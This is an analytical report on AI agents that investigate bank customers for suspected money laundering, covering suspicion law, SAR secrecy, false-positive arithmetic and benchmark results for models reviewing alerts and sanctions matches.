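# Risks of AI agents that investigate and flag people for suspected financial crime

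## How banks come to suspect a customer and what AI agents do

Money laundering means handling the proceeds of crime to hide where the money came from or who owns it. Drug dealers, fraudsters and corrupt officials have money they cannot explain, and they can use a bank account to make it look like wages, rent or a shop's takings. The legal definitions cover more than hiding. In the UK, a person commits a laundering offence simply by acquiring "criminal property", meaning someone's benefit from crime, while knowing or suspecting what it is. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime has estimated that launderers move 2 to 5 percent of world output each year, which is a very wide range. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) repeats this estimate.

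The state cannot watch every account, so the law requires banks to monitor their customers. Banks have long used software to flag suspicious activity and large staffs to investigate it. They now hand much of the investigation to investigating agents, which run on large language models (programs that read and write prose after training on a huge body of text). An investigating agent uses software tools to gather evidence about a flagged customer, recommends or makes a decision, and writes up the reasons. It can cast suspicion on an innocent person, clear a money launderer, or put a false statement into an official report, and the customer usually never hears of it.

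### From a cash deposit to a report

A hypothetical customer, Marta, owns a costume and party shop in the United States. In the second half of October she deposits $8,400, $9,200, $6,100 and $9,600 in cash into the shop's account, on irregular days. In the same period she wires $12,500, in two transfers, to an individual abroad. Her bank statement would look the same whether Halloween sales were good and she was paying the seamstress who makes her costumes, or an acquaintance was giving her drug money to mix with the shop's takings and telling her where to send it.

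US banks must file a routine report on any cash transaction above $10,000. People who want to avoid that report split their money into smaller deposits, which bankers call structuring, and banks use monitoring software to detect it. One filter described in FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the manual for US bank examiners, adds up smaller cash deposits over a period such as 15 days and flags them if they total at least a set amount, such as $30,000, which is less than the $33,300 Marta deposited.

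The filter produces an alert, a signal that somebody needs to look at a transaction or customer. Alerts can also come from a cashier who notices something odd or from a police inquiry. Sanctions screening, which compares customers and payments with lists of people and organisations that the law bans dealing with, may also produce an alert when it finds a similar name.

An analyst gives Marta's alert a first-level review, a quick look at who she is and what the bank expects from her account, and then either closes the alert or escalates it. When Marta opened the account, she told the bank to expect about $15,000 in cash a month, so the analyst escalates. In the second-level investigation, a more experienced colleague reads further back in the account, checks the bank's file on her identity and business, looks up the person who received the wires, and searches the news. The investigator then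 writes a conclusion and a recommendation. In the US, an individual or committee with the authority to decide takes over from there. In the UK, a "nominated officer" appointed by the bank does.

If the bank decides to report, it sends a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the national financial intelligence unit (FIU), which receives and analyses these reports. US banks must file with FinCEN, part of the Treasury, within 30 days of detecting facts that may justify a report, or within 60 if they cannot identify a suspect. The most important part of a SAR is its narrative, a free-text account of what happened and why it looks suspicious. The FFIEC warns that an inaccurate or disorganised narrative can make further analysis "difficult, if not impossible".

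After filing a SAR, the bank keeps watching the customer. The FFIEC expects it to have criteria for deciding whether to close an account after repeated SARs on the same customer. Police sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open so that they can follow the money, but the bank makes the final decision. Marta could lose her account without being charged with a crime.

The bank does not find out at any stage of this process whether Marta committed a crime. According to the FFIEC, banks do not have to confirm the underlying crime, because that is law enforcement's job. The FFIEC calls the decision to file a suspicious activity report "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus more on how a bank makes decisions than on individual decisions. Examiners should not criticize a bank for choosing not to file if it followed its own procedures, unless the failure to file was significant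 or there is evidence of bad faith.

### What the law means by suspicion

The threshold for a report is low. Under the federal rule, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any one of three things:

- The money comes from crime, or the transaction serves to disguise such money.
- Somebody designed the transaction to evade the reporting laws.
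- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is not the sort this customer would normally make, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The last of these is the broadest because it does not require suspicion of a particular crime. Marta's deposits would meet it if an investigator looked for an ordinary explanation and found none.

UK law requires individual bank staff to report when they know or suspect that another person is engaged in money laundering, or have reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting it. The official notes to the *Proceeds of Crime Act* (2002) describe the second part as a negligence test. An employee who fails to report because they did not suspect money laundering, but should have, commits an offence and can be imprisoned for up to five years. The section headed *Failure to disclose* applies the same two-part test to the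 nominated officer.

In *Jacob Gross v R* (2024), a laundering case in England's Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Thirlwall adopted the definition from an earlier case, *R v Da Silva*, that to suspect something is to think there is a "more than fanciful" chance that it is true. Mere unease is not enough, but the suspicion need not be clear or rest on reasonable grounds. To convict in *Gross*, the jury had to be sure that the money came from crime and that the defendant knew or suspected it did. Neither country's wording gives a probability. A bank can properly suspect Marta while believing that she is most likely honest.

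People often confuse suspicion with other things, starting with anomaly. An anomaly is a departure from a pattern, so whether something is anomalous depends on the pattern it is compared with. Marta's October is unusual compared with her September but ordinary compared with the October of other costume shops. In the FFIEC's opposite example, a check-cashing business that has always deposited large sums of cash looks normal by its own history but unusual for its type, because such a business should be withdrawing cash to pay its customers. The FFIEC also distinguishes anomaly from suspicion. A house sale, an inheritance or a gift can trigger an automated flag, but the 30-day period for filing a report starts only once someone has reviewed the transaction and determined that it is suspicious.

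A risk score ranks customers or transactions, usually by how closely they resemble past cases. A score of 87 out of 100 puts Marta near the front of the queue. Unless somebody has checked the scores against outcomes, it does not mean there is an 87 percent chance that she launders money. The score also comes with no reasons that she or anyone else could respond to.

A suspicious activity report (SAR) states that the bank suspects Marta and explains why, but it does not assert that she committed a crime. This distinction is real in law but can matter less in practice, because an official who opens a file containing her name, date of birth and account numbers may read it as an accusation.

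### Secrecy and protection from lawsuits

Marta will not learn of the report from the bank. In the US, bank employees may not disclose a suspicious activity report, or anything that would reveal that one exists, to her or in response to her lawyer's subpoena. The FFIEC says they also may not disclose that no report exists. This makes sense because if banks could tell customers they had not been reported, refusing to answer would reveal that a customer had been.

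A launderer who hears of an investigation can move the money, destroy records or agree on a story with others. Unlawfully telling a customer that the bank has filed a report about them, or may file one, is called tipping off. In the UK, section 333A of the *Proceeds of Crime Act* makes this a crime, and also covers revealing a laundering investigation. The disclosure must be likely to prejudice an investigation, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison.

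In *R v William Osmond* (2026), an investigator from the Serious Fraud Office telephoned a solicitor about £4 million that had passed through the firm's account. The solicitor rang the client the next day and flew to Malta the following week to discuss it. The Court of Appeal explained that prosecutors must show that such a disclosure was likely to do harm when it was made, but not that it did any. The US prohibition on such disclosures does not require even likely harm, so any disclosure outside the permitted channels breaks it.

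If Marta is honest, this secrecy harms her, because she cannot correct a mistake she does not know about. She has the seamstress's invoices, but nobody is allowed to tell her why they matter.

She also could not easily sue. US law protects a bank and its staff from liability to anyone for making a report or for not telling the customer about it. This protection also covers voluntary reports below the $5,000 threshold. The statutory text quoted by the FFIEC covers the report but does not mention closing the account.

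The UK's protection is narrower. Under section 338 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act*, it covers only an "authorised disclosure" made in good faith. A bank typically makes such a disclosure before it handles money it suspects, so that handling the money is not an offence. Parliament added this protection in 2015 to shield businesses that delay a customer's payment while they wait for consent from the National Crime Agency (Reed Smith, 2015).

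The law encourages banks to report suspicions, since they risk punishment for failing to report and very little in court for reporting an innocent person in good faith. Whoever sets up an investigating agent for a bank works under that incentive.

### What an investigating agent does

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent adds a loop around it. The model writes a request, say for Marta's last two years of transactions. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another request, and so on until it produces a conclusion. For Marta's alert the work might go like this:

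1. The agent reads the alert: which rule fired, on which transactions, for what amounts.
2. It queries the bank's own records, including old statements, the customer file, and earlier alerts with the notes that analysts left on them. The statements show that Marta's cash deposits jump every October.
3. It searches outside the bank, in company registers, sanctions lists and news archives. The register confirms that the shop exists. A search for the person who received the wires returns dozens of people with that name, one of whom went to prison for smuggling.
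4. It weighs innocent explanations. Halloween accounts for the cash. Nothing yet accounts for the wires to a private person, and the agent has to settle how much a common name in an old court report is worth.
5. It recommends closing the alert, escalating it or filing a SAR, sometimes with a stated level of confidence.
6. It drafts the write-up, which is a short note if the alert closes and a full narrative if the bank is going to report. By hand, the final stages of a SAR take between 25 and 315 minutes, on a FinCEN estimate that Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, cite for a design that splits such steps among several cooperating agents.

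The fourth step matters most legally, at least in the US, where an unusual transaction becomes reportable only if the bank has examined the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation. An agent that never looked at previous Octobers would wrongly conclude that there was no explanation.

Older software does none of the steps in this list. It produces a flag or a number, and a person has to find out what is behind it. Rule-based software flags transactions that cross a threshold. Nie and colleagues describe the familiar weaknesses: thresholds stay fixed while offenders learn to pay in just below them, and a bank can go years without updating the profile it drew up when the customer opened the account. Scoring models are statistical programs that learn from past cases which combinations of features went with suspicion, so they can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down as a rule.

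Vendors see a market in that remaining work. Baran Ozkan, who runs the compliance-software company Flagright, argues in PYMNTS's *AI Moves Compliance From Detection to Investigation* (2026) that the bottleneck has shifted from detecting suspicious behaviour to investigating it. He estimates that resolving one false alarm costs $10 to $30. This is a vendor's estimate, but at that rate a bank with a million false alarms a year would spend $10 million to $30 million resolving them, which explains the commercial interest.

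An agent can use evidence in almost any form, including invoices and newspaper articles as well as figures, which is an advantage over rules and scores. But its work is harder for the bank to explain. The FFIEC expects a bank's management to document its filters and thresholds and be able to explain them. A bank can print out a rule and get the same answer each time it runs the rule on the same data. An agent has no list of thresholds to print, and its conclusion can depend on the wording of its instructions or on which searches it ran, so two runs on the same file can differ.

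### Drafting, recommending and closing alone

"The bank uses an AI agent" can describe three quite different arrangements.

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent only drafts the report. Human investigators study Marta's account and decide whether to report her. If they do, the agent turns their findings into a narrative. The danger is that the agent writes a false sentence and nobody catches it in proofreading.

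In other cases, the agent does the research and recommends an outcome, which a human reviewer approves or overrules. The reviewer formally makes the decision, but judges Marta from the file the agent assembled. If the file omits her activity in previous Octobers, the reviewer has to think to look for it.

A bank can also let the agent close alerts alone, most plausibly at first-level review, with human staff handling whatever it escalates. If Marta is honest, this may be the best arrangement for her, since her case could be over in minutes without a stranger reading her statements. Staff can catch a wrong escalation when they review it, but if Marta is a launderer and the agent accepts the Halloween story, nobody at the bank will see the alert unless someone samples the closed ones. When the agent closes the alert alone, no person at the bank has formed a view of Marta, which fits poorly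 with an English test of suspicion that depends on what a person thinks.

An agent could in principle also file SARs alone, but the FFIEC assumes in its description of the process that an individual or a committee decides whether to file.

### How far banks had gone by late 2026

The best figures come from supervisors and cover finance in general. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how UK financial firms behave. It found that 86 percent of firms used some kind of AI, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. The share was 75 percent in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and 58 percent in 2022.

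The 2026 survey found that 80 percent of respondents had deployed agents and only 2 percent gave them a high degree of autonomy. Those numbers appear in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*. The percentages are rough because about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire and they described themselves. Third parties provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and only 24 percent of firms reported a deep understanding of such systems.

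A global survey gives a lower figure than the UK's 80 percent. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance with the Bank for International Settlements, the International Monetary Fund and other partners, covers 203 financial technology companies and 149 traditional institutions. It found that 52 percent were adopting agents, with 29 percent running pilots and 23 percent further along. Among the traditional institutions, the total was 45 percent. The gap with the UK figure probably reflects differences in the firms surveyed, the global survey's earlier date and loose use of the word "agent", which a firm may apply to an assistant that answers staff questions.

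There is less evidence on anti-money-laundering work, and it comes from sources closer to the vendors. A survey by Chartis Research and the software company Hawk found that just over 20 percent of banks had AI fully in operation in anti-money-laundering monitoring. Most of those systems may not involve agents, because the figure also counts older machine-learning methods. In the same survey, 84 percent of banks planned to spend more on agents over the next two to three years.

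If only one firm in fifty gives any agent much autonomy, then agents that closed laundering alerts on their own were probably still rare in late 2026, and agents usually wrote drafts or made recommendations instead. This inference is uncertain because firms rated their own agents' autonomy, and a bank that lets an agent close thousands of simple alerts within fixed limits might well not have called that "high".

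## What counts as a false positive and how many to expect

A false positive is a wrong flag. People who work on financial crime use the term for three different errors:

- A reviewer closes an alert without escalating it. Banks count these by alert. If an analyst thinks of Halloween and closes Marta's case, the bank records a false positive, although nothing has happened to her.
- A bank files a SAR that investigators never use. This is a count by report.
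- An innocent person suffers a consequence, such as a blocked payment, weeks of questions or a closed account. This is a count by person, and it is the one Marta would care about.

A case can be an error on one of these counts but not on the others. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026) examined how banks check their customers. The full text of its study, *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend*, contains invented reports modelled on real ones, because the Dutch FIU's database is a state secret. In one, money passes quickly through a woman's account, most of it from a website that sells sexual images, and she does not seem to control it. The bank suspects that somebody is exploiting her, reports this and closes her account. The alert was sound and the police may well use the report, so neither would count as a false positive, even though an innocent woman has lost her bank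 account.

A bank can also lower one false positive rate while raising another. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 alerts a month, closes 900 and reports 100, and the police use 20 of the reports. Managers who are worried about blame then tell staff to report anything they cannot fully explain, and the number of reports rises to 300. False positives by alert fall from 90 to 70 percent, so the bank can truthfully say it has cut false positives. But if the police still find only 20 reports useful, the unused share rises from 80 to 93 percent, and the FIU receives 200 more useless reports on people. An investigating agent tuned to escalate more would have the same effect.

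Banks have an incentive to do this. The *Statement on Effective Monitoring* (2024) from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, lists "alert productivity" among the measures banks use to judge their monitoring. This usually means the share of alerts that lead to a case or a report. The statement also describes banks gradually lowering their threshold for filing, and warns that defensive reporting is unlikely to give the police useful information.

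The number of false positives depends partly on the unit counted. In a survey by EY (2018) of mostly European banks, 53 percent of respondents had systems that raise alerts for each account, so an honest customer with three accounts can produce three false positives. Banks may also count the transactions they report differently. If a fraudster takes 100 payments from one victim, one Dutch bank may report a single total and another may report 100 transactions, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026).

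### Where "90 to 95 percent" comes from

Vendors and bankers often say that 90 to 95 percent of alerts are false. Furst (2017) attributes the figure to the consultancy PwC in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software vendor's website. Two surveys that report counts give a better idea of what the figure could mean.

The 19 large US banks covered by the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, or roughly 4 for every 100 alerts. If "false" means that no SAR followed, about 96 percent of the alerts would be false. The ratio is rough because one SAR can cover several alerts, and some SARs start with a cashier instead of an alert. The institute represents banks and considers the current rules outdated, so it has a reason to publicise waste.

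EY's survey divides the alerts by outcome and by type of banking:

| What happened to the alert | Retail | Corporate | Wealth management | Markets (trading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led to a SAR | 14.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Worth investigating, but no SAR | 9.1% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 6.2% |
| Came from a data error | 1.1% | 15.0% | 0.3% | 9.0% |
| Closed at first-level review | 75.7% | 69.0% | 84.7% | 84.6% |

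In retail banking, 77 percent of alerts were false positives if we count only data errors and alerts closed at first-level review, and 86 percent if we count every alert that led to no SAR. In corporate banking, the figures were 84 and 94 percent. The popular claim therefore fits the second, broader definition best. It is strange, though, that this definition counts alerts as false even when an investigator thought they were worth a proper look.

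The claim is also based on the bank's own decisions, which do not prove guilt or innocence. Some of the 90 to 95 percent of alerts that the bank closed will have concerned launderers, and some of the people flagged in the remaining 5 to 10 percent may have been innocent.

False positives look even more common when counted by report. Among the US banks that kept records, a median of 4 percent of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Multiplying this by the share of alerts that became SARs gives about one alert in 600, although police can use a report without contacting the bank. FIU-the Netherlands received over 3 million reported transactions in 2025 and declared 92,043 suspicious, about 3 percent. The other 97 percent can't all be counted as errors, because fixed criteria triggered 60 percent of the reports. For example, a credit card payment above €15,000 is reported to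 the FIU even if no one finds it suspicious.

Of the reports based on someone's suspicion, the FIU declared about 7 percent suspicious. This is a rough calculation from the FIU's published shares, and the FIU can receive a report in one year and declare the transaction suspicious in a later one. About half of the suspicious transactions concerned people who were already under investigation.

Nobody has a good figure for how many innocent people false positives harm. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that the number of unusual transactions reported by Dutch banks rose from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024. It also heard from customers whose banks had refused or closed their accounts. It could not establish how many reports involved money laundering, partly because when the Financial Intelligence Unit labels a case file as laundering, it counts every report in the file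 as a laundering report. The auditors also read a sample of 1,015 reports and could not work out why the bank had filed 4.3 percent of them.

### Why a low base rate makes most flags wrong

Most alerts would be false even with quite good software, because launderers are rare among bank customers. The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait being looked for, which here is involvement in laundering.

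A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. Its monitoring software flags half of the launderers and 2 percent of everybody else, with one alert per flagged customer. That produces 500 alerts on launderers and 19,980 on honest customers. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 500 out of 20,480, or 2.4 percent.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any base rate. Write $b$ for the base rate, $d$ for the share of launderers whom the software flags and $f$ for the share of honest customers whom it flags. Then

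$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.001}{0.5 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.999} \approx 0.024$$

Most flagged customers are honest because there are 999 honest customers for every launderer. The bank would have to flag only about one in 2,000 honest customers, instead of one in 50, for half its alerts to be correct while still catching half the launderers.

Now the bank adds an investigating agent that correctly classifies 90 percent of the alerts on launderers and 90 percent of those on honest customers. It escalates 450 of the 500 launderers and 1,998 of the honest customers, so the staff have 2,448 cases to read instead of 20,480. Precision rises to 18 percent, which means more than four in five of the people the agent escalates are still honest. The agent also closes the alerts on 50 launderers. Another 500 launderers never triggered an alert, so no agent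 that only reviews alerts could have found them.

It is easier to see what the agent adds by working in odds. Before any flag, the odds that a customer is a launderer are 1 to 999. The software is 25 times as likely to flag a launderer as an honest customer (50 percent against 2 percent), so an alert brings the odds to 25 to 999, or about 1 to 40. The agent is nine times as likely to escalate a launderer (90 percent against 10), which brings them to 225 to 999, or about 1 to 4.4. Each stage multiplies the odds, so the result depends heavily on where they started:

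| Share of customers who launder | Precision of the alerts | Precision after the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 69% |

The software and the agent each perform equally well in every row. No bank knows its true base rate, so a bank can't work out from the agent's test results how many of the people the agent escalates are innocent.

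A second agent with the same error rates would raise precision in the middle row from 18 to 67 percent, but only if its errors were independent of the first agent's. Two agents built on the same language model could easily make the same mistakes, such as missing a fraudulent invoice that looks legitimate or flagging an innocent person because of a common name.

The example also shows why a single accuracy figure is useless here. The agent judges 90 percent of alerts correctly, but a program that closed every alert unread would be right on 97.6 percent of them and catch nobody. The 50 missed launderers are also hard to find afterwards among 18,032 closed alerts. A random recheck of 100 closed alerts would find no launderer about three times in four, so banks need more than a small random sample to check for missed cases.

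### The argument for automation

The case for giving this work to agents rests on three premises:

1. Most alerts are false.
2. Agents can clear false alerts as well as analysts can.
3. The time saved goes to serious cases.

If all three hold, a bank that uses agents should catch more crime with the same staff.

The claim that most alerts are false is well supported if we count by alert. An agent could also save a lot of time on reviews, since 67 percent of investigators in EY's survey did first-level reviews and only 22 percent did second-level investigations. However, data errors caused 15 percent of the alerts in corporate banking, and a bank would do better to fix the data than to investigate those alerts faster. When a bank trains or tests its agent on old closed alerts, "false" only means that its analysts did not report them. If those analysts routinely closed alerts on a certain kind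 of launderer, the agent will score well by doing the same.

It is much less certain whether agents clear alerts as well as analysts do, because banks rarely know how often their analysts are wrong. A fair comparison needs to measure how often agents and analysts each close an alert on a launderer, and how often they each escalate an alert on an honest customer. Benchmarks with known answers can provide these rates for agents, but there is less evidence from working banks.

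Some of the most detailed production figures come from OCBC, a bank in Singapore. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe one month in which three full-time analysts used a new system for finding money mules, people whose accounts fraudsters use to move stolen money. It works in stages:

1. A statistical model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week on 280 features, such as the ratio of money coming in to money going out.
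2. A standard calculation works out how much each feature contributed to a customer's score.
3. A language model turns the ten largest contributions into a short written explanation for the analyst, who decides.

The language model doesn't gather evidence or recommend decisions, so this system is not fully an investigating agent. The detection results mostly reflect the statistical model's performance.

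The bank's main measure is yield, the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirm as mules. Yield was 89 percent, against 61 percent for the old rules, a figure that combines five rule-based reports. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. On these numbers, confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month, while false positives, counted by alert, fell from about 82 to 33. However, it is unclear what the 89 percent covers, because the paper also derives it from 100 reviewed cases a week over four weeks, which is 400 cases rather than 302.

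This is consistent with the 2.4 percent in the invented example, because OCBC's analysts can investigate only about 100 cases a week and so see the very top of the ranking, where mules are common. Yield does not count the mules further down. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the model catches about 82 percent of mules at its chosen threshold, but they could calculate this only on cases that analysts had reviewed, so a mule whom nobody ever suspected does not count as a miss.

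"Confirmed" means only that an analyst agreed with the alert after seeing the score and the explanation, either of which may have made the analyst more likely to agree. The comparison with the old rules was not a controlled trial. The team also compared three language models' explanations, but on just 20 alerts, all of them confirmed mules. The models sometimes overstated a feature's contribution tenfold. The test included no innocent customers, so it did not show whether a model would write an equally convincing explanation of why an innocent customer looks like a mule.

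### Where the saved time goes

First National Bank of Omaha, a US bank with $34.6 billion in assets, says that agents halve the time it needs to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The supplier, Nasdaq Verafin, also reports a 50 percent time saving in *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, but only for the work of two agents, one for sanctions alerts and one for enhanced due diligence, the closer checks that banks make on higher-risk customers. It adds that the bank can redirect "up to 50% more investigator capacity" to more valuable analysis.

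Halving research time is plausible, since much of the work is copying information out of several systems. But an agent can also save time by skipping a relevant company record, and Nasdaq Verafin's summary gives no error rate. This is a serious gap for sanctions alerts because true matches are extremely rare. The Bank Policy Institute found a median true match rate of 0.00004 percent when banks screened payments and accounts, and some banks had no true customer matches. An agent could clear sanctions alerts for months without a visible mistake and still miss a true match.

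The Omaha and Singapore figures do not measure how many offenders the bank wrongly cleared, what happened to the innocent people it flagged, or whether the police used its reports. They also do not show what investigators did with the hours they saved. "Up to 50% more" capacity is an upper limit on what the bank could redirect.

Dutch banks have been more open about their plans. They expected to cut about 2,600 of their 13,000 anti-money-laundering jobs within two years, partly because AI was taking over routine work and partly because they had cleared their backlogs, according to DutchNews.nl's *Banks expect to cut 2,600 money laundering check jobs* (2025). Jaap van der Molen, head of financial crime at ABN Amro, called the current approach a "negative business case" because banks spent €1.4 billion a year on it, while the authorities seized about €400 million in criminal assets in 2024.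 EY also found in 2018 that saving money was the main reason for spending on financial crime technology.

A bank can cut jobs and still do more work on serious cases. Suppose a department has 100 investigators, divided as in EY's survey, with 67 on first-level review and 22 on second-level investigation. If agents halve the time needed for first-level review, they free the equivalent of about 33 people. A bank that then cuts a fifth of its staff, as the Dutch banks planned, can still move about 13 people to second-level investigation, raising that team from 22 to about 35. If it cuts a third, it has nobody left to move. The agent is the same in both cases, so whether the saved time is spent on serious cases depends on the bank's budget.

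## How often agents escalate or close the wrong alert

An agent that reviews alerts can escalate one it should have closed, or close one it should have escalated (a miss). To count these errors, a tester needs an answer key with the right decision for every alert, and the results depend heavily on where the key comes from.

### What makes a decision wrong

Suppose an agent closes the alert on Marta, the costume-shop owner, because it attributes her cash deposits to Halloween sales. If she is laundering drug money, the agent was wrong about her, though it may have made the best decision it could on the evidence. If she is honest but the agent missed her unexplained wire transfers abroad, it was right about her but still broke the bank's policy. An analyst reviewing the same file might have either closed or escalated the alert.

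A tester can therefore compare the agent's decision with the truth about the customer, with what the policy requires given the evidence, or with what an analyst decided. The truth matters most to Marta and the police, but banks rarely learn it. The policy is a fairer standard for the agent, because the law requires banks to report suspicions, not prove them. Most tests use analysts' decisions, which banks already have on file.

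Disagreeing with an analyst is also different from getting a fact wrong. If the agent reads a $9,200 deposit as $92,000, anyone can find the mistake by checking the bank statement. Whether four cash deposits and two wires are enough to escalate is a judgement, and careful analysts can disagree about it. *KYBench* (Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi, 2026), a test of agents that search for bad press about businesses, treats disagreement between people on about one case in six as normal.

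This limits what agreement can tell us. If analysts make the right decision on a share $h$ of alerts, the agent does so on a share $a$, and their errors are unrelated, then the share of alerts on which they agree is

$$h\,a + (1-h)(1-a)$$

because they agree when both are right and when both are wrong. Take an agent that agrees with the analysts on 65 percent of alerts. If the analysts are always right, the agent is right 65 percent of the time. If the analysts are right only 80 percent of the time, the agent is right 75 percent of the time, and even a perfect agent would agree with them on just 80 percent of alerts. If the agent has picked up the analysts' own mistakes from old cases, agreement makes it look better than it is.

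Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi, who published their test through the software vendor Taktile, tried to fix errors in the answer key by letting agents correct it. They hired compliance experts to record bad press about 47 real businesses. When an agent found something the experts had missed, and a further check confirmed it, the agent got credit. But if the experts had wrongly flagged a business, an agent that disagreed still lost the point.

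### How far models agree with analysts

The most direct test on money-laundering alerts is L1 AML Bench, which the company Bretton AI released in December 2026. It gave 14 frontier models 79 cases at first-level review. To pass a case, a model had to make the correct escalation decision and also produce a defensible record, meaning a written account whose facts are accurate and whose reasons an examiner can check. Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, gives the pass rates of the top five:

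| Model | Company | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 43% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 33% |

The order of these scores means little, because first and second place are two or three cases apart out of 79, and chance alone could move any score by about 10 points.

Across all 14 models, decisions matched those of human analysts in 65 percent of attempts, but only 28 percent of attempts also had a write-up that met the standard. More than half of the correct decisions came with a write-up that failed. Randall concludes that AI at best "catches less than half", which misreads the 43 percent, because a model could fail a case by correctly closing a harmless alert but documenting it badly.

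The 65 percent figure is also hard to judge without knowing how many of the 79 cases the analysts escalated. With the mix of retail alerts in EY's survey, an agent that closed every alert without reading it would have matched the first-level reviewers 76 percent of the time. The benchmark probably has a larger share of cases that need escalating than an ordinary queue does, since it would otherwise test very little.

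The models did much worse on complicated cases. When a case involved ten or more counterparties (people or companies on the other side of the customer's payments), the average pass rate was 13 percent. On 24 of the 79 cases, every model failed. Those cases may have been very hard, the standard for the record may have been very strict, or some answers in the key may have been wrong.

Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged harmless activity. A common view in the industry is the opposite. In a post quoted by Fintech Brainfood's *The Benchmark Will Eat Finance*, Soups Ranjan, who runs the fraud-prevention company Sardine, says that most language models by default "think everything is fraudulent". Both could be true, because the direction of the errors depends on the model, its instructions and the mix of cases, so a bank can't assume that an untested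 agent will escalate too often rather than too rarely.

Bretton AI has a commercial interest in these results because it advertises its own investigating agents in *AI agents for financial crime compliance* and gains if banks decide that a general-purpose model is not good enough by itself. It also advertises that one customer's escalations from first-level review fell by about 95 percent, but an agent could cause that drop either by clearing harmless alerts very well or by missing launderers.

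A second benchmark, FinCrimeBench from the evaluation company Cove Labs, found similar weaknesses in earlier models. *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong* (O'Donoghue, 2026) reports that Cove Labs tested models from four leading providers on 110 expert-written fraud scenarios. The best model gave the right risk rating 67 percent of the time and the other three between 46 and 53 percent, according to Fintech Brainfood, whose author has a declared interest in Sardine. Cove Labs ran 342 evaluations between January and April 2026, fewer than the 440 needed for all four models to answer every scenario, so the models may not all have faced the same questions. A wrong rating also doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. If the answer key rates a case "high" and the model rates it "medium", a bank might escalate it either way.

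### A sanctions test with known answers

Sanctions screening is easier to test than money laundering, because there is a definite answer to whether a customer is the person on the list. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) uses this to measure how often models wrongly escalate or wrongly close alerts. It tests three models that anyone can download and run locally, because Huyut works for a Turkish bank and Turkish banks have to keep their main computer systems in the country. Huyut wrote down the hypotheses and statistical tests before running any model on the study data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

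The test worked like this:

1. Huyut took 7,103 entries for people on the UK and EU sanctions lists and invented 12,200 bank customers. Of these, 1,200 were sanctioned people, often with a name spelled differently or a small error in the date of birth. The other 11,000 were innocent, and many of them had the same name as a sanctioned person or a similar one.
2. Ordinary name-matching software compared the customers with the lists and raised alerts.
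3. Each model received the alert, the customer's details, the full list entry and a 291-word bank policy. The policy let it close an alert only if the date of birth clearly conflicted with the list or the name was clearly a different name. Small date errors, such as swapping the day and the month, did not count as a conflict.
4. For comparison, a simple rule applied the policy's date test exactly and escalated everything else.

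The table below gives the results with the standard name matching. The percentages cover only the sanctioned people who triggered an alert, and the last column excludes some faulty test records.

| Reviewer | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened | Sanctioned people missed | Missed, without faulty records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 24.4 | 1.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
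| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The models saved a lot of work by escalating fewer innocent customers. Of the 1,653 who triggered an alert, the rule escalated 298 and Gemma escalated 7. Most of the difference came from customers who shared a birthday with a sanctioned person but had a different, similar-looking surname. The rule could not determine whether two similar surnames were the same name, so it escalated all of these customers.

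To pass Huyut's safety test, a model needed a miss rate at most 2 percentage points higher than the rule's, allowing for chance. All three models passed. Huyut then noticed that the rule had missed some sanctioned people, which should have been impossible, and traced this to a bug in the program that generated the fictional customers. The program was supposed to change one digit in the day of birth. When the result was not a usable day, it wrote the 18th instead, so a sanctioned person born on the 30th could become a customer born on the 18th. Under the policy, those dates conflict, so the reviewer should close the alert.

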